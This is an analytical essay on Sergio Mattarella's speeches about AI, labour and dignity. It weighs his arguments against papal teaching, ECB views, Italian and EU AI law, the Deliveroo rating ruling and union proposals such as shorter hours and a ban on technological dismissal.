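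He also gave no example of a rule that a company had ignored, so the accusation rests on his authority. Europe's dependence is much better documented, but dependence on foreigners and the power of private companies are separate problems. A successful European AI company would reduce the dependence but could make the problem of private power worse, since Italians would then face an equally powerful firm with better connections in Brussels. Mattarella's concern with accountability would apply just as much to that company, and he seems to mean it generally. Il Giornale's *Il monito di Mattarella sull’AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he told visiting jurists that governments and international bodies must restore their "lost authority" over private entities of immense financial and technological power, with no mention of where these are based.

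### The pope on work

Mattarella drew on Pope Leo XIV to link AI to the dignity of labour. The pope's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, deals with the human person in the age of AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The date, like the pope's choice of name, therefore presents AI as a question about labour, as factory work was in Leo XIII's time.

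Mattarella took from the text the principle that AI must respect each person's abilities and must not reduce anyone to "a marginal element of automated processes". He also took from it the idea that work remains "a fundamental dimension of human experience", because besides providing a living, it is a place of expression, relationships and contribution to the community.

This is very close to Mattarella's account of work at Cosenza, but the pope adds relationships. An office or a building site gives people colleagues, and someone who does the same tasks alone at home through an app has fewer. But the encyclical does not supply the premise that was missing at Cosenza, since a choir or a volunteer ambulance service also gives people colleagues. A secular listener may reasonably want an argument that does not depend on the pope, and Mattarella has one, because he could drop the quotation and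 still rely on Articles 1 and 4.

The phrase about marginal elements is more useful because it comes close to defining the "devaluation" of work that Mattarella had warned of at Pontedera. It suggests that work is devalued when the process no longer needs the worker's abilities. That can happen while employment and wages hold steady, so the ECB's figures would not show it.

### Training and its limits

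Mattarella said that every great innovation brings hopes and fears. He wanted people to govern change wisely rather than demonise it, so as to bring out its "immense positive effects", protect people's dignity and increase citizens' awareness, "and therefore their freedom".

That last step explains why he stressed understanding so heavily. He said that 99 per cent of the world's population is "a mere passive user" of the new technologies, and that only a few people can understand how they work or take part in programming them. He called this a trend that must be reversed "with urgency". He gave no source for the figure, and it cannot be literally right, because many people have no access to these technologies. It is more believable as a rough way of saying that few people can program, since one per cent of humanity is about 80 million people. But a single figure cannot show a trend, and the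 share of people who can make a computer do something new may well be growing, now that they can ask for a program in ordinary Italian.

Mattarella had discussed training at greater length on 16 May 2025 in Turin, at the International Labour Organization's training centre, which was celebrating its sixtieth anniversary. He called training, continuous updating and the proper use of skills indispensable for making the right to work "effective and universal". "Effective" is the word used in Article 4, so he was treating training as one of the conditions that the Republic must promote, in line with his proposal at Reggio Emilia. He also said that it would be illusory to ignore the scale of the changes that AI brings. If people direct these changes responsibly, he said, they could become "a powerful ally" of more dignified work.

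In Turin, Mattarella also agreed with the centre's director that there can be no lasting peace without fair wages, social protection and respect for trade union freedoms. He praised the organisation for bringing governments, workers and employers into the same discussions. This matters because understanding a technology does not give anyone control over it. A warehouse worker could learn in a machine learning course exactly how the software sets her pace, and she would still have to work at that pace. She would need a union, a law or a sympathetic manager to change it.

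Mattarella's message to the Knights of Labour in March 2026 contains a second reason for caution. The entrepreneurs' conference in Florence was to discuss the harm Italy suffers because it struggles to make use of so many well-trained young people. Mattarella called this attention valuable and said the problem goes beyond those who move abroad for a better life. He described it as a challenge for all institutions and for business, which risk appearing "unequal" to the country's needs. If he is right, Italy already trains people whom it then fails to employ. More AI courses would not help them much unless firms also offered jobs that used their training and paid enough to keep them from leaving.

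### The appeal to the European Union

Mattarella said in Venice that no country can face the challenge alone and that the European Union "must make a leap" from stating principles to taking concrete decisions. In his view, Europeans had discussed the strategies at length and now had to put policies into effect. He asked the member governments to give up their "timidity and reservations" and stop holding back common action.

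EU countries have a strong case for acting together. In the speech where she gave the cost of training runs, Lagarde said that the EU makes up one-fifth of the world market for AI and that its customers provide about a quarter of the leading American technology companies' revenue. Those companies could disregard Italy alone much more easily than they could give up a quarter of their sales.

Mattarella did not say which decisions he wanted, and "concrete" covers at least two kinds, enforcing rules and building AI capacity. He called producing rules "necessary" and wanted Europe to go on to make things work in practice. Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026) describes several European Commission initiatives to promote AI in strategic sectors and finance very large data centres, in line with the 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi,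 Lagarde's predecessor at the ECB. So the Union had already gone some way beyond principles, at least on paper. Lagarde argued in Geneva that Europe had largely missed the gains of the first digital revolution and must not miss those of the second.

The two programmes can conflict. A government in a hurry to catch up will be tempted to be lenient with the firms it relies on to do so. Building also does little for the people with whom Mattarella began. A data centre in Lombardy would make Europe less dependent on American suppliers, but it would not help a claims handler replaced by software, even if that software ran in Italy. Faster adoption, the aim of the Commission's initiatives, might even mean that workers like her lose their jobs sooner.

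Lagarde was also less confident than Mattarella about how far anyone can govern AI. "We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations," she said in Venice, according to The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026), but she said Europe could prepare for it. The ECB had put 109 banks through a simulated cyberattack that used AI, and she intended to write to their chief executives to demand serious investment in resilience. She also called for worldwide rules modelled on the Cold War agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, a more ambitious proposal than any of Mattarella's. The ECB has a defined task in preparing banks and the power to carry it out, but Mattarella named no institution with a comparable task for workers.

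## The October 2026 speech on wages, robots and algorithms

Mattarella addressed work on three consecutive days in October 2026. On the 20th he sent a message to a parliamentary inquiry, on the 21st he decorated the new Knights of Labour, and on the 22nd he presented the Stars of Merit for Labour at the Quirinale. Italian Network's *Consegnata dal Capo dello Stato Mattarella le Stelle al Merito del Lavoro* (2026) reproduces most of his speech on the 22nd, in which he said more about AI than in any of his Labour Day speeches. After remembering the miners who died in the Arsia disaster of 1940, he warned against "technocracies" that use science to gain power based on profit instead of democracy. He had already made that complaint in Venice, and he now applied it to robots, wages and the software that manages people.

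### Humanoid robots and the Luddites

Mattarella expected humanoid robots to arrive "in the order of tens of thousands in the next few years". He said he did not want to see this ceremony replaced, some decades from now, by "a competition for the most diligent humanoid". The guests applauded, according to Avanti's *Lavoratori, non schiavi delle macchine* (2026).

The joke works because diligence and merit are different. A candidate for the Star must be at least fifty and have worked for at least 25 years, and the award honours what that person did in those years. A robot might stack pallets for just as long without a mistake, but it would deserve no more thanks than any other machine.

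Tens of thousands of humanoids is a small number compared with the roughly 24 million people who work in Italy. Even if 50,000 all went there and each replaced one person, they would take about one job in 500. But they could matter more later, because if AI takes over office work, displaced clerks might turn to manual and care jobs, and capable humanoids would threaten those jobs too.

Mattarella told his audience not to fear these technologies or regard them with hostility, "with a belated neo-Luddite return". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, a tactic the historian Eric Hobsbawm described as "collective bargaining by riot". People now use the name for anyone who opposes new technology, which is a little unfair because many Luddites objected mainly to employers who used machines to lower wages and evade the customs of the trade. Mattarella made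 a similar complaint about employers later in the speech, so he was rejecting the Luddites' methods more than their grievance.

He set one "indispensable condition" for welcoming the machines, which is that "women and men" and their communities must always remain responsible for governing change, making strategic choices and setting the rules on social impact. The words "women and men" exclude only the machines, since a board of directors that replaces 500 workers with robots also consists of women and men. The word "communities" gives the people who bear the consequences a claim to take part in the decision.

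Mattarella thought the European Union seemed aware of this responsibility, because it plans European platforms and AI systems and wants to double its number of digital specialists by 2030. This is weak evidence, since the new specialists could easily end up building the labour-replacing systems he worries about.

### Wages as a cost, machines as an investment

Discussing Europe's social model, Mattarella criticised people who treat decent wage growth as "a cost to be reduced to obtain competitiveness" rather than as something employers owe to the worker's dignity. He said the same people welcome investments meant to replace workers "regardless of their effectiveness". He added that he was not indifferent to the "necessary increase" in companies' productivity.

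If a company raises its clerks' total pay by €100,000 a year, it reports higher costs, and its shareholders may complain. If it spends the same sum on software to replace some of the clerks, it can announce an investment, perhaps before anyone knows whether the software can do the job.

Such investments exist. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call some automation "so-so", meaning that it is just good enough to replace workers but hardly more productive than they were. The workers lose their wages, and prices barely fall, so customers have little more to spend elsewhere. Public policy can also influence the choice between machines and workers. From 2017 Italy let companies deduct 250 per cent of the cost of certain digital equipment from their taxable income. Its taxes on work, meanwhile, were high, as Mattarella complained in 2019. The deduction made machines cheaper relative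 to employees, although it was not meant to eliminate jobs and much of the equipment helps the people who use it.

His remark about productivity limits the claim considerably. If the software works well, productivity rises and the clerks lose their jobs, and he says nothing in that sentence to condemn this. Higher wages also give employers a stronger reason to automate. Mattarella could answer that this is partly good, because a firm that pays well has to look for machines that really raise output, while one with cheap labour can put off modernising for years. That fits his 2017 warning against competing by devaluing work. But the displaced clerks benefit only if another employer wants to hire them.

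At the same ceremony a year earlier, he spoke mainly about wages and did not mention AI by name. Mattarella (2025), in *Interventi del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alle cerimonie di consegna*, described employment as a building with prestigious, well-paid jobs on the upper floors and unwanted insecurity on the lower ones, "sometimes beyond the limit of exploitation". He saw signs that a decade of falling wages was ending. He argued that wages had been Italy's main means of reducing inequality and sharing the benefits of innovation fairly. Yet many families were falling into poverty even though at least one member worked, while some top managers earned hundreds or even thousands of times as much as employees.

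He supported this with labour's share of income, the part of gross domestic product that goes to workers. He said that the International Labour Organization had found a significant worldwide fall between 2014 and 2024. The organisation put the fall at 0.6 percentage points, from 53.0 to 52.4 per cent, which came to about a trillion dollars in 2024. He added that the European Central Bank had noted a similar problem in Italy, where shareholders gained from the recovery after Covid but real wages did not keep up. Generative AI can explain very little of this, since most of the decade had passed before companies began to use it. But the figures make it harder to assume that workers will automatically share in whatever AI produces.

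In the same speech Mattarella listed the divisions among workers, including one between those who use advanced technology and those who are "not in a position to do so". The size of the employer seems to matter a lot. Istat, the national statistics office, found that among firms with at least ten workers, the share using AI rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 16.4 per cent in 2025, when it had reached 53 per cent among those with more than 250. Il Giornale's *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, Francesco Maria Gennaro, UIL, eletto primo presidente* (2026) reports the figures, which count companies and do not measure how many employees use the tools or whether they earn more.

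### A few rich men and many Lazaruses

At Cosenza Mattarella had argued that the end of work would destroy human creativity. In October 2026 he opposed it for a different reason, saying that it could restrict freedom itself and lead to an "increasingly dual organisation of rights", in a society divided between a few rich men and "many, many" Lazaruses. In Luke's parable, the beggar Lazarus lies at the gate of a rich man who feasts every day, and longs for his scraps.

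He also said that those who want to leave work behind "wrongly" consider it a form of alienation. That is too sweeping, because although plenty of work isn't alienating, people in the lowest-level jobs might find the description accurate.

The economics of the parable are simple. Most people live by selling their labour, and if the owners of machines no longer need to buy it, they keep the income. The British economist James Meade imagined this future in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), with a few enormously rich owners of automated industries and much of the population competing to be their butlers and kitchen maids. He wanted to prevent it by spreading property ownership widely, and he later proposed that the state hold a large part of the nation's shares and pay everyone a dividend.

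The basic income proposed on Beppe Grillo's blog and Maurizio Ferraris's digital welfare system have the same aim. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year to a fund for all American adults. If any of these schemes worked, Lazarus would have enough to eat. So the end of work will make most people poor only if nobody changes who owns the machines or who gets the income from them, although Mattarella could fairly ask why the owners would agree to either change.

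Mattarella probably would not consider cash payments enough. In 2025 he said that the remedy for low pay should be a choice in favour of development, not "chasing welfare policies". In the 2026 speech he said that power organises itself in shared, democratic institutions to secure the well-being of the whole society. "This is why work is a vehicle of democracy," he concluded.

The conclusion comes abruptly, but he had offered a possible link the year before, when he pointed out that employees and pensioners provide the largest part of the state's tax revenue. A government that depends on millions of taxpayers has to keep them reasonably content, whereas one funded by five AI companies would worry mostly about those companies. Workers can also strike, but people living on a basic income could not put pressure on the owner of an automated factory that way.

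Alaska is a small example of the dependence this creates. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Residents could still vote, but they could not put pressure on the state by striking, because the dividend was not payment for work.

Italy's pensioners are a counterexample. They have no labour to withdraw either, yet every Italian government takes them seriously because they vote and are organised. They make up roughly half the members of the CGIL, the country's largest union confederation. People can evidently keep political power after they stop working. It is less certain that people who had never worked could gain it, since these pensioners won their rights and built their unions while they were working, and a generation without that history would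 have to organise itself from nothing.

Ownership matters more than income here, and Mattarella came closer to addressing it in his speech to the Knights of Labour on 21 October. He mentioned AI there in connection with monopolies, not jobs. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mattarella* quotes him as saying that the problem of monopolies was returning in new fields such as satellites and artificial intelligence. He recalled that Luigi Einaudi, a liberal economist and later president, had told the Constituent Assembly that monopolies were to blame for unemployment and inequality. "The control of monopolies is, that is, freedom," Mattarella said, and he described national and European rules as the means to it. He also criticised so-called magnates who are impatient with the community's rules. Sky TG24's *Mattarella* (2026) reports that he spoke of young people's fear of "subjugation or marginalisation".

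Breaking up a monopoly would do little for a worker replaced by software, who is no better off if ten companies sell that software instead of one. Public ownership would go further. Article 43 of the Constitution lets the law transfer certain firms that provide essential services or hold monopolies to the state, or to communities of workers or users, in return for compensation. Citizens who owned the machines would rely on the government instead of the generosity of billionaires, but a government that paid everyone's income would be hard to oppose.

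Income alone therefore does not fully address Mattarella's point about democracy. A secure share in ownership, along with unions or other associations that the state does not control, might address most of it, even without full employment.

### Software that gives orders

Mattarella said he did not want "new, insidious forms of subjugation" to develop, including "through a perverse use of algorithms". An algorithm is a set of steps for carrying out a task, such as deciding which worker gets which shift. Several news reports instead printed "logarithms", a mathematical term. They include Sky TG24's *Mattarella* (2026), which put the word in its headline, and Italpress' *Lavoro, Mattarella "Evitare che dai logaritmi nasca un nuovo asservimento"* (2026). Mattarella may have misspoken. Sky TG24's quotation also has the "commitment" of workers' organisations where the circulated text has their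 "battle", so the reporters were perhaps quoting the speech as he delivered it.

He gave no example, but an Italian court had already ruled on one. The food delivery company Deliveroo used to rate its riders on reliability and on their willingness to work at the busiest times. Riders with the best ratings could book the following week's shifts on Monday morning, while the others had to wait until the afternoon and choose from what was left. Riders who missed a shift, or cancelled it less than 24 hours before it started, could lose points. On 31 December 2020, in a case brought by CGIL unions, the Bologna labour court ruled that the system discriminated against riders because it treated those who were ill or on strike the same as those who missed shifts for no good reason.

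Deliveroo had stopped using the system by then, but the case helps explain the word "insidious". No manager had to forbid a strike or threaten anyone, because a rider who joined one found fewer good shifts the next Monday and had nobody to argue with about it.

A rating like this also rewards people who never refuse a shift, so software can lead to the conditions Mattarella described in his message of 20 October to Chiara Gribaudo, who chairs the parliamentary inquiry into working conditions in Italy. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro*, he said that digitalisation, AI and new forms of employment require attention to the risks of excessive workloads, long hours and job insecurity. He had not named these risks at Latina in 2025. In the message, he also cited an International Labour Organization estimate that more than 840,000 people worldwide die each year from health problems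 associated with these factors. The estimate covers overwork and insecurity whatever their cause, so it doesn't show how many deaths, if any, AI causes. It does support his view that safety at work includes mental health as well as falls and machinery.

### What the law already requires

Italy's law on AI was a year old when Mattarella spoke. Article 11 of Law 132 of 2025 requires employers to use AI safely and transparently, with respect for human dignity and without discrimination, and includes better working conditions among its purposes. Article 13 lets lawyers, architects and other professionals use AI only to support work that remains mainly their own, and requires them to tell clients that they use it. Most of this is worded much like Mattarella's speeches and is nearly as general.

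The employer's duty to tell workers about AI is more concrete but incomplete. Law 132 refers to an older rule on what employers must disclose, which Parliament narrowed in 2023 to "fully automated" systems. A company whose supervisor clicks "approve" on every shift the software suggests can argue that its system is not fully automated. Other rules cover part of this gap. The Workers' Statute of 1970 generally requires a union agreement or official permission before an employer installs equipment that could monitor staff remotely. But it exempts the tools people use to do their jobs, which are now often the ones that record the most.

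European law is stricter about software that manages people. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes systems as high-risk if they select job applicants, assign tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or evaluate performance, and it requires human oversight of these systems and advance notice to workers. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. A separate directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to decide whether to suspend a worker's account or dismiss them. This comes close to meeting Mattarella's condition about human hands, at least for riders and drivers.

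None of these rules addresses his economic complaint. An employer may replace a whole department with software that complies with the AI Act. Italian law requires a justified reason for dismissal, but in 2016 the Court of Cassation, the highest court for such cases, accepted that reorganising to increase profit can qualify, even when the company is not in difficulty.

Collective agreements can go further than the law. The metalworkers' national agreement of 2016 gave each employee a right to 24 hours of training over three years, well before Mattarella praised the idea at Reggio Emilia. In 2021 the delivery company Just Eat agreed with the unions to employ its riders and pay them by the hour, which removes much of the pressure that a rating system relies on. But the quality of agreements varies. In his 2025 speech Mattarella condemned "pirate contracts", which barely representative unions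 and employers' groups sign to lower pay and protection. He said that companies and unions had deposited more than a thousand national agreements with the state's economic and labour council. A weak union that accepts lower wages will probably not insist on seeing the code of an employer's algorithm.

### Unions, employers and the observatory

Sky TG24 and Italpress mostly quoted the speech without comment. Avanti, a socialist daily, ran a sympathetic article whose title means "Workers, not slaves of the machines". Meanwhile, the unions and employers were setting up the kind of joint forum Mattarella had often called for.

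Law 132 created an observatory on AI at work, chaired by the labour minister. It is supposed to define a national strategy, monitor the effects on employment and promote training. It includes a council of social partners, with representatives of 18 employers' associations and 11 unions. At the end of October 2026 the council elected its first president, Francesco Maria Gennaro of the UIL, one of Italy's three main union confederations, with over 75 per cent of the vote. The vice-presidency went to Confindustria, the largest employers' association. This is progress for anyone who wants dialogue, but the council can only advise, and it elected its president more than a year after the law took effect.

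Gennaro set out the UIL's demands on 2 December, without referring to Mattarella's speech. Il Giornale's *Francesco Maria Gennaro, Uil* (2026) quotes his call for a chapter on algorithms in the Workers' Statute, a ban on "technological dismissal" and a change to the law on dismissal for business reasons, so that employers cannot use AI as a pretext. He was commenting on a survey by the polling firm Youtrend in which only 14 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect. A further 40 per cent thought the effect would depend on regulation and 16 per cent on training, while 73 per cent feared that AI would escape human control. Mattarella tends to give training more weight than these respondents did.

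A ban on technological dismissal would give workers a right they could enforce in court. Employers could object that it protects old tasks at the expense of productivity, citing Mattarella's 2019 warning against purely defensive positions. They could also avoid it by not replacing people who retire. The change to the dismissal law seems easier to defend, because a judge could then ask whether the software actually does the work, a question Mattarella accused some people of not asking.

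Gennaro's other main proposal was to share the "technological dividend" through shorter hours at the same pay. Domenico De Masi also wanted shorter hours, as a step towards freeing people from work, but the UIL proposes them for people who keep their jobs. Those people would still have wages, colleagues and the power to strike, so the proposal answers the argument about Lazarus better than a basic income does. It would be affordable only where AI raises output enough to pay for the lost hours, which so-so automation would not do.
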